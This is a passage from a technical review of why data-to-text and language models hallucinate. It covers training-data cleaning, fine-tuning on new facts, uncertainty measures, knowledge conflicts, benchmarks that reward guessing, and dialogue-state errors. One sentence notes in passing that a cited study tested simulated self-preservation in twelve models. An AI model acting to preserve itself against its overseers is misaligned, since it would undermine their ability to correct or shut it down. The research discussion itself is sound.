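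They then trained a sequence-to-sequence network on the original data, on the fully cleaned data, and on two partly cleaned versions. The table shows errors as a percentage of slots on the original test set, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for the same network with a reranker, which chooses the candidate text that seems to match the input best.

| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | All errors | All errors, with reranker |
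|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 | 4.27 |
| Only added slots corrected | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 | 3.09 |
| Only missing slots corrected | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 | 0.53 |
| Fully cleaned | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Cleaning the training data removed 94% of the errors without the reranker and 97% with it. Cleaning also helped more than reranking. The network trained on the original data made errors on 1.80% of slots even when the reranker used the slot checker, compared with 0.97% for the network trained on cleaned data without a reranker. A hand check of 100 texts per version, all from the network with the reranker, gave similar results, with 22 missing slots after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data.

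Cleaning the data lowered the error rate of a second network, SC-LSTM, only from 31.51% to 29.37%. SC-LSTM has a built-in mechanism for controlling which slots it expresses. Dušek and colleagues suspect that it needs more slot values replaced by placeholders than their set-up provided.

### Why most of the errors were omissions

These results provide strong evidence about omissions but little about hallucinations. The network trained on the original data added almost no slots, so cleaning the data could hardly reduce additions. Without the reranker, additions rose slightly with the cleaned data, from 0.06% to 0.20%.

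References in the E2E dataset mostly err by omission. In *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers compare 100 E2E test inputs with their references. The reference left out a slot in about 24% of cases and contradicted one in 4%, but the workers found no added slots.

The test inputs also made omissions more likely. They averaged 6.91 slots, compared with 5.52 in training, so the network had to write longer descriptions than were typical in training. Many inputs contained all eight possible slots, so the network could not add a slot that was missing from the input, and the slot checker does not detect invented details outside the slot list.

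Variation in wording may also contribute to omissions. Suppose 80% of the references state the price, in five equally common ways, and the other 20% leave it out and end the sentence. Each way of stating the price then has a probability of 16%, so ending the sentence, at 20%, is the most likely choice. This could help explain why a network that searches for likely texts can still omit facts that most references include.

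Dušek and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning also made the training data more varied. The number of distinct inputs rose from 4,862 to 8,362, although the number of texts fell by a fifth because the researchers removed overlaps with the test set. The network may have improved partly because it was trained on more combinations of slots. The researchers argue that accuracy mattered more than variety, because errors also fell on a cleaned and more varied test set, from 10.31% to 1.72%. This argument is weak, since training on varied inputs should help most on a varied test set. A better control would keep the new inputs but put errors back in at the original rate.

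### Cleaning without handwritten patterns

Instead of handwritten patterns, Nie and colleagues used a second neural network that reads a description and predicts the value of each slot, or "none" if the text doesn't mention it. This network has to learn from the same flawed pairs, so they trained it in rounds:

1. The network learns from the original pairs of inputs and texts.
2. It predicts a new input for every text.
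3. The program keeps the 40% of predictions with the highest confidence, and drops any slot in them whose confidence is below average for that slot.
4. The network trains on these pairs, and the process repeats from step 2.

After five rounds, the network relabelled the whole training set. The share of training pairs with a missing or conflicting slot fell from 35.50% to 16.31%. Without the repeated rounds, it fell only to 25.14%.

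Nie and colleagues then trained a basic sequence-to-sequence network on each version of the data. When trained on the original data, the network produced texts with missing or conflicting slots for 69.37% of the test inputs. This fell to 2.07% with the automatically relabelled data, nearly as low as the 1.75% with data relabelled by handwritten rules.

The 69.37% is the share of texts with an error, whereas Dušek and colleagues' 15.94% is an error rate per slot. With 6.91 slots per text, each with an independent 15.94% chance of being wrong, about 70% of texts would contain an error. The two studies' results for a plain network trained on the original data are therefore very close.

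The method needs mostly correct training data. Nie and colleagues say it would not work on data as noisy as RotoWire, where the second network would learn too many wrong matches to correct itself.

### Removing what the basketball tables do not support

RotoWire has the opposite problem from E2E, because its journalists added a great deal. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Hongmin Wang found that only about 60% of the reports' content could be traced to the tables. Wang sorted 157 unsupported statements from 30 reports by subject. Earlier games and career records accounted for 44%, and the teams' schedules for 21%. The rest were descriptions of moments during the game, combined statistics for several players, or judgments, such as that one player had carried the team.

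To build a cleaner dataset, RotoWire-FG, Wang wrote rules that match the numbers in a report to the table. The rules keep a run of sentences about the same player or team if at least one number in it matches, and delete the rest. This shortened the average report from 334 to 206 words. Wang also added games from 2017 to 2019 and new table entries, such as points per half, so that the tables would support more of what journalists write.

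Wang retrained three existing networks on the trimmed reports and tested them on the original test set. Precision here is relation generation precision.

| Network | Precision, original reports | Precision, trimmed reports | BLEU, original reports | BLEU, trimmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues' copying network | 74.8 | 79.9 | 14.2 | 8.7 |
| Network with a content plan | 87.5 | 91.5 | 16.5 | 10.3 |
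| Network that tracks players and teams | 91.9 | 93.1 | 16.1 | 10.2 |

BLEU fell mainly because the networks trained on the cleaner data wrote shorter texts, while the test references still contained everything the journalists had written. A developer who relied on BLEU would therefore have rejected the cleaner data.

Precision rose by only one to five percentage points, a much smaller effect than on E2E. This may understate the benefit, because most of what Wang deleted was about past games and schedules, which the fact extractor ignores. A network could therefore stop generating false claims about them without any change in its score. Between 7% and 20% of the facts that the extractor did recognise were still wrong. The third network also became repetitive after training on the trimmed reports, producing one sentence after another about which team had the "superior shooters".

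### Revising the references by hand

People can also correct the sentences themselves. Parikh and colleagues built ToTTo by pairing tables with existing Wikipedia sentences and having annotators revise each sentence to fit its table. One table lists the German sprinter Gabriele Becker's results. In the original sentence, "she" was selected to run at the 1995 World Championships, both individually and in the relay, after winning a national under-23 title.

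The annotator first highlighted the cells that support the sentence, such as the year, the championships and the two events. The annotator then deleted everything the table doesn't support, including the national title and the selection, and replaced "she" with Becker's name so that the sentence would make sense on its own. A second group of annotators then corrected the grammar. The finished sentence says only that Becker competed at the championships in both kinds of event.

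Annotators found no support for about 30% of the candidate sentences, which were left out of the dataset. They deleted something from 85% of the examples, and the average sentence shrank from 26.6 to 15.9 words before the later repairs. Most disagreements about deletions were over verbs, presumably because it is hard to say whether a table of results supports a word like "selected".

Networks trained on carefully revised references still produced unfaithful sentences. Human judges rated 93.6% of the references as faithful, but only 76.2% of the sentences from the better of two pretrained networks. Parikh and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that networks hallucinate even when their references are faithful. However, they did not train a network on the unrevised sentences, so the study does not show how much the revision helped.

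A reference that is faithful to the table can also train a network to add unsupported facts, because the annotators saw the whole table but the networks received only the highlighted cells with their headings and titles. One reference says that a motorcycle season consisted of six races, which the annotator could check by counting rows. The network's input did not include all the rows, and the network wrote "eight" instead. In a sample of 100 references, 13 required a comparison across rows, columns or cells.

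### Unsupported text in fine-tuning data

Large language models usually learn a particular task through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning uses the same training formula, so the argument about $q$ still applies. But a pretrained model can already write and may need only a hundred examples, few enough for people to correct by hand.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, ran an experiment much like the E2E one, but with hospital notes instead of structured data as input. The references were summaries that doctors had written for their patients. These summaries often contain facts missing from the notes, such as something the doctor knew but never recorded. Two medical students marked the unsupported facts in 100 summaries, and the researchers removed or replaced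 them. The table shows averages for 20 new patients.

| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, prompted | none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning cut hallucinations by about 40% for both models without causing more omissions. The summaries varied a lot and there were only 20 per model, so some of the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 did about as well without examples as with cleaned ones, which suggests that the flawed examples hurt its output and the clean ones helped little. This fits Merimi and colleagues' finding that LLaDA's entailment score fell when they put human-written references in its prompt.

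Cleaning the fine-tuning examples cannot remove additions that come from a model's pretraining. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) attributes many unsupported statements after fine-tuning to patterns that the model learned earlier from general text. In its example, a patient record lists only "antibiotics" as the treatment for pneumonia, but a model may write "amoxicillin", a common prescription, even if no fine-tuning example contained such a mistake. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a specialised subject included extra information from its pretraining in about 40% of its answers.

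Unfaithful texts can even be useful in training if the model learns to avoid them. Duong and colleagues generate them for this purpose. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) similarly train models on summaries in which GPT-4o has marked the unsupported words. They report that all three training methods they tried made new summaries more faithful.

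### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

In recent experiments, even true statements caused hallucinations if the model did not know them before fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters on simple questions, such as what a country's capital is. The model already knew the answers to half of the 16,000 training questions but not to the other half. The researchers set aside other known facts for testing.

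The smallest model's accuracy on those facts first rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it memorised the new answers. When training included only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. An extra training term that kept the model's predictions close to an earlier copy's reduced the drop to about 2 points.

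Kaplan and colleagues traced the damage to interference between similar names. They taught the model that made-up places were in real countries. Training on 10,000 of these facts lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points when the made-up places had realistic names like "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 points when they had random codes instead. The model learned the new facts equally well in both cases.

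Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies to control exactly which facts a model had learned. When all the training examples about one attribute, such as a person's university subject, were new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it had already learned about. The model also gave less weight to the person's name in the question. Adding a few already learned facts at the end of training largely restored this weight and reduced the errors.

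Fine-tuning on true references can make a model's longer texts less accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on Wikipedia text with training on text that the model has written. When Llama 2 7B described book and film plots, 47.4% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning. The share was 25.8% after training on Wikipedia's plot summaries, and 59.1% after training instead on the model's own descriptions, from which a program had removed claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The prompts contained only a title, so a model trained on the Wikipedia summaries had to learn to produce details that it often didn't know.

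These three studies measure whether answers are true, not whether an input supports them. In data-to-text generation, the model doesn't need to remember that Blue Spice is a riverside pub, because the input includes that fact. But when a reference adds Tuscan beef to a menu and the input doesn't mention it, the model can reproduce it only by memorising or guessing. Unsupported additions in references may therefore do the same kind of damage as new facts in question answering. If they also make the model rely less on its input, they could cause errors about facts that are in the table. An experiment could test this by fine-tuning a current model on two versions of the same tables and texts, with and without the additions, and counting both contradictions and additions in its output.

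## Why models err even on clean, complete input

Better references don't remove every error. After training on the corrected E2E data, Dušek and colleagues' network still got 0.97% of slots wrong, and large language models make mistakes even when they receive no references. Researchers have proposed several other causes, with much stronger evidence for some than for others.

### Word habits

Many words in a generated sentence hardly depend on the data. In "x is an affordable Italian restaurant", a network could predict "is", "an" and "restaurant" for almost any entry in the database, and needs the input only for the name, "affordable" and "Italian". Training rewards every correct word equally, so a network gets much of its score from learning how such sentences are usually worded. When the input only weakly affects its predictions, it produces the usual word. This is presumably why Wiseman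 and colleagues' network wrote that a visiting team had won "in front of their home crowd".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives an extreme example. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model's prediction depends only on "out of", so it is the same for both sentences. If the model gives "her" a probability of $a$ and "his" the rest, it is wrong with probability $1-a$ in the first sentence and $a$ in the second. Its average error rate is one half, however long it trains.

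Modern networks receive the whole input, so they don't have to make this error, but they may still make it. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) cites a 2018 study of image captions by Rohrbach and colleagues. In that study, a captioning network's predictions tended to resemble those of a model trained only on captions, rather than those of a model trained to recognise objects in pictures. The effect may be weaker in data-to-text generation, because a table is easier to read than a photograph. But one of Xiao and Wang's networks, trained on ToTTo, wrote that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award "for his performance in janet gaynor", putting the actress's name where the stock phrase needs a film title.

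Such examples make word habits a plausible cause, but they can't show how many errors these habits produce, since even a common wrong phrase may have another origin.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the much stronger claim that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. They argue that because training rewards text that resembles human writing and the model must always produce another word, it continues fluently whether or not it has any grounds for what it writes. This is a reasonable explanation of why errors read so well, but it doesn't show that errors are unavoidable, because the model can write "unknown" or end the text. Their experiment on twelve models tested simulated self-preservation, not text written from data.

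### Uncertainty about the next word

Xiao and Wang proposed that networks hallucinate where they are unsure what to write. Let $V_h$ be the set of words that the input would not support at a certain point in the text. If the program draws the next word at random, the probability of a hallucination at that point is

$$P(y_t \in V_h) = \sum_{v \in V_h} p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Small probabilities add up over a text. At 0.5% per word, about 26% of 60-word texts would contain at least one unsupported word.

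As their measure of uncertainty, Xiao and Wang use entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more words. High entropy can be harmless, for example when a network splits the probability between "affordable", "cheap" and "inexpensive". Xiao and Wang therefore train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. If all of them spread the probability over the same words, the uncertainty comes from the data (aleatoric uncertainty). If each gives a different word most of the probability, the networks have not learned what belongs there (epistemic uncertainty). The epistemic part is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

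Suppose three networks each give a probability of one third to the same three words. The entropy is 1.10 for each network and for their average prediction, so the epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference between the two, is zero. Now suppose each network gives 98% to a different word and 1% to each of the others. The average prediction is the same as before, but each network's entropy is only 0.11, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.99.

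Xiao and Wang took the sentences a network generated on ToTTo, ranked them by average entropy, and assessed three groups of 5% each by hand.

| Average uncertainty | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| Middle | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 |
| Lowest | 99.0% | 100.0% | 72.8 |

The relationship is strong, but fluency fell along with faithfulness. Some tables are probably just difficult for the network, and then everything about the sentence gets worse. To see whether lower uncertainty would actually prevent hallucinations, Xiao and Wang changed the beam search so that it subtracts a penalty from the score of each candidate text:

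$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the epistemic uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Faithful | Fluent | Covers less than the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 92% | 34% | 40.1 |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 41% | 33.6 |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 52% | 27.4 |

With only 100 sentences per setting, the five-point gain could be chance, and it almost disappeared at the higher penalty. The penalty more clearly made sentences convey less. One sentence originally gave an Olympic competitor's score, team and year. Under the highest penalty it gave only the name and score, although the omitted team and year were correct. Uncertainty was a good warning sign for this network, but reducing it did little to make the text more faithful.

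A large language model's uncertainty is not a dependable warning sign of hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty on responses from the RAGTruth collection, which covers data-to-text generation, summarization and question answering. They measured how often a response with a hallucination gets a higher uncertainty score than one without. Guessing would give 50%, and most types of measure did only slightly better. Two measures based on word probabilities reached 64% to 75% for Mistral 7B when the responses were of similar length, but they were near or below 50% for two Llama 2 models. For the larger Llama model, response length was the best predictor, at 75%.

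The study is recent, but the three models date from 2023 because Agnimo and colleagues needed open models whose responses people had already marked. The poor results may be partly due to the further training that chat models go through after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Xiao and Wang acknowledge that a model can also be confidently wrong. For example, it would assign a high probability to a stock phrase that it has seen thousands of times, even where the phrase is wrong.

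### Longer inputs and calculations

Among the larger Llama 2 model's responses in Agnimo and colleagues' data, 27% of the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Longer texts have more room for errors. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate per word, the longest responses would have to be about six times as long as the shortest to produce this difference. The three tasks may also differ in both response length and difficulty, in which case some of the apparent effect of length is due to task difficulty.

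The number of facts in the input has a smaller effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), nine open-weight models put sets of one to nine triples into words, and an LLM judge scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. The average fell from 4.53 for a single triple to 4.36 for four or more. Some decline is inevitable, because each text gets a single score and more facts give more chances for a mistake.

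The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, dropped from 3.69 to 3.25, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 4.95. Under a second judge, which Kochelka and colleagues found less reliable, gpt-oss-120b also declined, from 4.95 to 4.66. Osuji and colleagues' largest models also declined only moderately on inputs of up to 69 triples. A longer list of facts is therefore a minor problem for good current models, as long as the text only has to restate them. Weather forecasts, which had the most errors in the QUINTD study, also require the model to condense days of measurements.

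Calculation is a better-supported cause. Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, and the question contains everything needed to find it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 always answered two or three, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as seven. These models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure to a model poorly suited to the task, not to missing knowledge.

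Letter counting is an unusually awkward test because the model doesn't see individual letters, but the same kind of failure occurs with tables, whose rows it can see. In Eida and colleagues' study, people judged 44% of Llama 3.1 8B's claims about quantities to be false. A model that writes such a claim straight away has to choose between "most" and "some" without having written down a count.

A model that writes out its steps can count before it writes the report, but its text can still be inaccurate, as Chiang and colleagues found with step-by-step basketball reports. One could test arithmetic directly by giving a model two tables for the same game, only one of which includes the half-time totals.

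### When the data contradict what the model knows

Facts that a language model learned during pretraining may conflict with the data in the prompt. Kochelka and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how much harm this does. They started from questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak topics, and used a language model to turn the questions and answers into triples. They made counterfactual versions by replacing names, places and dates with others of the same type, and fictional versions by using invented names. This gave 2,847 sets of triples, of which 1,023 were factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional.

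The nine models described every set of triples in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany with about 25,000 speakers, producing 102,492 texts in total. The prompt told them to use only the triples and to keep all values exactly as given. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling cannot explain their errors.

There were too many texts to mark by hand, so the researchers marked 540 and used them to refine the instructions for an LLM judge. They then marked 108 new texts to test several judges. Claude Opus 5 agreed with their marks most closely but was too expensive to run on the full set, so they chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the main judge and compared it with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They report agreement as weighted kappa, in which large disagreements count more than small ones.

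| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, first 540 texts | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with people, 108 new texts | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness lost on counterfactual input | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| Fluency lost on counterfactual input | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| Large models' texts with a hallucination | 0.6–0.7% | 3.2–10.7% |
| Medium models' texts with a hallucination | 1.3–2.4% | 6.9–15.2% |
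| Small models' texts with a hallucination | 3.6–12.8% | 13.0–15.9% |

The ranges in the last three rows cover inputs that the models themselves had classified as factual, fictional or counterfactual. With Kimi as the judge, the two large models (each with more than 100 billion parameters) hallucinated in fewer than 1% of their texts. The rate for the same texts is at least five times as high with DeepSeek as the judge. Large and small models differ under both judges, but the exact rates depend heavily on the judge.

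Kimi gave an average faithfulness score of 4.49 for factual input and 4.44 for counterfactual input. This small gap may not be real. On the texts that people had also marked, Kimi's scores were 0.35 points too high for factual input but only 0.16 too high for counterfactual input. The extra 0.19 points for factual input are almost four times the gap and could explain all of it. They can't simply be subtracted, though, because the researchers deliberately chose many poor texts for marking.

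Kochelka and colleagues also asked the models to classify each set of triples as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time, and the small models were close to the 33% expected from guessing, so many of the altered facts probably did not contradict anything the models had learned.

Regrouping the texts by whether each model had labeled the input factual or counterfactual does not reveal a hidden conflict, at least in the medium and large models. Large models scored 4.94 on inputs they had labeled factual and 4.92 on those they had labeled counterfactual. Medium models did better on inputs they had labeled counterfactual (4.80 against 4.72). Small models did worse on them (3.44 against 3.88), but since they could hardly tell true from false, those inputs may just have been harder to put into words.

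In a few clear cases, a model relied on its own knowledge instead of the input. When an altered triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620, despite the instruction to preserve all values. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Kochelka and colleagues tried a stronger prompt, which told the models to treat every triple as authoritative even if it seemed false. The average score fell by only 0.012, but Llama 4 Scout's fell by 0.188.

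In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found a much stronger conflict. They first established each model's own answer to a question by asking it in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then gave the model passages that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

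When GPT-5.2 had to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. But when models only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, the conflict made almost no difference. This difference between tasks may explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Putting a triple into words is close to copying, because the model can copy each value directly into the sentence. Sun and colleagues also used only contradictions that the model would detect. Kochelka and colleagues' result is therefore encouraging for plain descriptions of records, but it may not hold for a report that has to interpret or explain them.

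Models also sometimes follow the input over their own knowledge. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and rely on what it knew, its accuracy was 89.2% with passages that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with absurd contradictions, and 33.7% with plausible ones. A plausible error in a database is therefore likely to appear in the generated text, as faithfulness to the input requires.

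The same conflict can affect judges. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. A model reported its contents correctly, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. This kind of bias would exaggerate the penalty for counterfactual input. It is unclear why DeepSeek found a larger effect, but Kochelka and colleagues' checks don't support bias as the explanation. DeepSeek judged 45% of the counterfactual sentences they tested to be factual, and it was about equally strict, compared with people, whether or not it judged a sentence factual.

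Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, had Llama 2 7B answer 5,000 questions about films from sets of triples that included the answer. For each response, the researchers measured how closely the model's internal representation of its answer resembled its representations of the relevant triples. Wrong answers tended to have a weaker match, which the researchers interpret as the model falling back on memory. But the correlation was only 0.15, so the match accounts for about 2% of the variation, and a weak match does not show what the model used instead of the data.

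They also suspected that the model relied too much on the few triples that link the question directly to the answer, but the evidence for this is poor. Among answers with a weak match, 10.9% were wrong when the model's attention was concentrated on those triples and 22.2% when it was more spread out. For a simple question these triples contain the answer, so the model is presumably right to concentrate on them.

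### Training and grading that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model which fits its training text well will make errors even if that text contains none. Their main idea is that producing correct statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

Take a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random but plausible errors. One can use the model to sort them, by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share that it sorts wrongly (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

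$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

where $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the sets of valid and erroneous responses to a prompt $c$. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their actual share of the text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise the model could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

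The bound is most useful for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

When the fact is in the prompt, however, a model can detect errors by comparing statements with the input. For example, if a triple places Blue Spice in the riverside area, the model can recognise "in the city centre" as wrong. A good model may separate correct statements from incorrect ones almost perfectly. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so the theorem allows even a perfectly calibrated model to make no errors.

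Calculations are different, because the model may be unable to recognise the right answer even when it has the data. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of statements about half-time scores. There are many possible wrong scores for each right one, so the second term is small, and nearly 20% of the scores a well-calibrated model writes would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that looking up more information may not help with this kind of error.

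The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors, so it does not cover the effect of divergent references.

The bound applies to models after pretraining. Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

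$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

In data-to-text generation, a model can leave out a detail, which is equivalent to answering "I don't know". BLEU can make guessing worthwhile instead, as with the actors' names that LLaDA invented in Merimi and colleagues' study. A metric that checks every statement against the table removes this incentive to guess. But guessing can't explain why a model changes a value that the input states plainly, since copying the value would score better under any sensible metric. Kalai and colleagues' argument therefore explains unsupported additions and wrong calculations better than it explains changed values, such as the date of the battle.

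### Fluency and accuracy come apart

A model can learn the patterns that make its writing fluent from any text in the language. Accuracy also requires a few words in each sentence to match the input, and sometimes requires a calculation. If the input gives a different price range or cuisine, "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" is wrong but as fluent as the correct sentence.

Model size affects accuracy more consistently than fluency. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned twelve older models on five datasets and found that larger models in the same family were usually more accurate, though the gains were uneven. On WebNLG, one entailment-based score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 between two sizes of T5 but was 0.57 for both the 7-billion and the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In Kochelka and colleagues'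 newer set, faithfulness also generally increased with size, but fluency did not. Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Qwen3.5 9B for faithfulness (4.94 against 4.84) but lower for fluency (3.76 against 4.13).

The difference between faithfulness and fluency is clearest in Upper Sorbian, where the large models scored 4.85 for faithfulness, nearly as high as in English, but only 3.53 for fluency. They got the facts right but had too little training in the language to express them well. The small models' faithfulness score fell from 4.70 in English to 1.43, mostly because they often failed to produce a sentence in Upper Sorbian at all, which the judge's instructions treated as a failure of faithfulness. None of the researchers who marked texts spoke Upper Sorbian, but they could check the facts because it is closely related to Czech and Slovak. The fluency scores are less certain, since Kimi scored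 half a point lower than the human markers on average, and this gap varied between languages.

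## Errors in dialogue systems

A system that books restaurant tables also generates its replies from structured data, but part of that data is the system's own interpretation of what the user said. If the interpretation is wrong, a reply that is faithful to the data will still mislead the user.

### A booking for six

Suppose a user wants a cheap Italian restaurant for Friday evening. A task-oriented system, which is one that completes jobs such as bookings, might handle the request like this:

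| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| User's words | "Somewhere cheap and Italian in the centre, for six on Friday at 19:15" |
| Dialogue state | food = Italian, price range = cheap, area = centre, people = 6, day = Friday, time = 19:15 |
| Database result | Trattoria Roma has a free table, and the system books it |
| Dialogue act | inform (name = Trattoria Roma, people = 6, day = Friday, time = 19:15) |
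| Sentence | "I've booked a table for six at Trattoria Roma on Friday at 19:15." |

The dialogue state is the system's record of what the user has asked for so far. A state tracker updates it after each turn. Another component queries the database and chooses the dialogue act, which specifies what to say next. The generator then puts the act into words.

When a user asks for a table for six and the system replies that it has booked "a table for five", the mistake may be in the dialogue state or in the wording. In a state error, the tracker recorded five people, so the system booked a table for five and reported this correctly. In a wording error, the state and the booking both have six people, but the generator wrote "five". A slot checker that compares the sentence with the dialogue state or act will catch the wording error but miss the state error, because there the sentence and the data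 agree. Catching a state error requires a comparison with the user's own words, which means interpreting the same request that the tracker got wrong.

State errors are usually worse than wording errors, since they change the booking itself and not only its description. But faithful wording helps to expose them. Suppose a user asks for a table for six and the tracker records five. If the generator writes "a table for five", the user can object. If it happens to write "six", the user will find out at the restaurant. Many systems also have a "confirm" act, which asks the user to check a value before the system uses it. This only works if the question states the recorded value correctly.

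### How often the state is wrong

Much of the evidence on state errors comes from MultiWOZ, a collection of over 10,000 dialogues about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services. Pairs of crowd workers wrote the dialogues. One played a user with a goal, and the other played the system, searched a database and filled in the dialogue state.

The workers who annotated MultiWOZ 2.0 made many mistakes. For *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had other annotators check the original turn by turn, and their corrections affected about 40% of the turns. In one dialogue, the state recorded a request for Turkish food a turn too late. In another, it gave "Thursday" as a train's departure time instead of its day. But about 98% of the individual slot values stayed the same, mainly because most slots are empty at any point in a dialogue. Many of the corrections were minor. The most common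 changed an empty slot to "don't care", the label for a user who has no preference.

The corrected version, MultiWOZ 2.1, still had many errors. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) changed the states for another 17.3% of user turns. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) started from version 2.1 rather than 2.2 and changed 41% of the turns in the validation and test sets. Five computer science students who compared a sample of the new labels with the old ones preferred the new label in about 20% of cases and the old one in about 1%.

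Wrong test labels make trackers look worse than they are, because correct predictions are scored as errors. Ye and colleagues measured joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every slot in the state is right. All eight trackers they tested scored 5 to 17 percentage points higher with the new test labels, although the training labels had not changed. The best tracker, STAR, rose from 56.4% to 73.6%.

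STAR got 98.85% of individual slots right, but about a quarter of turns still had at least one wrong slot because each state has 30 slots. If errors were independent, $0.9885^{30}$, or 71%, of states would be completely right, which is close to the actual figure of about three quarters. A mistake can also count several times, because the state carries over from one turn to the next.

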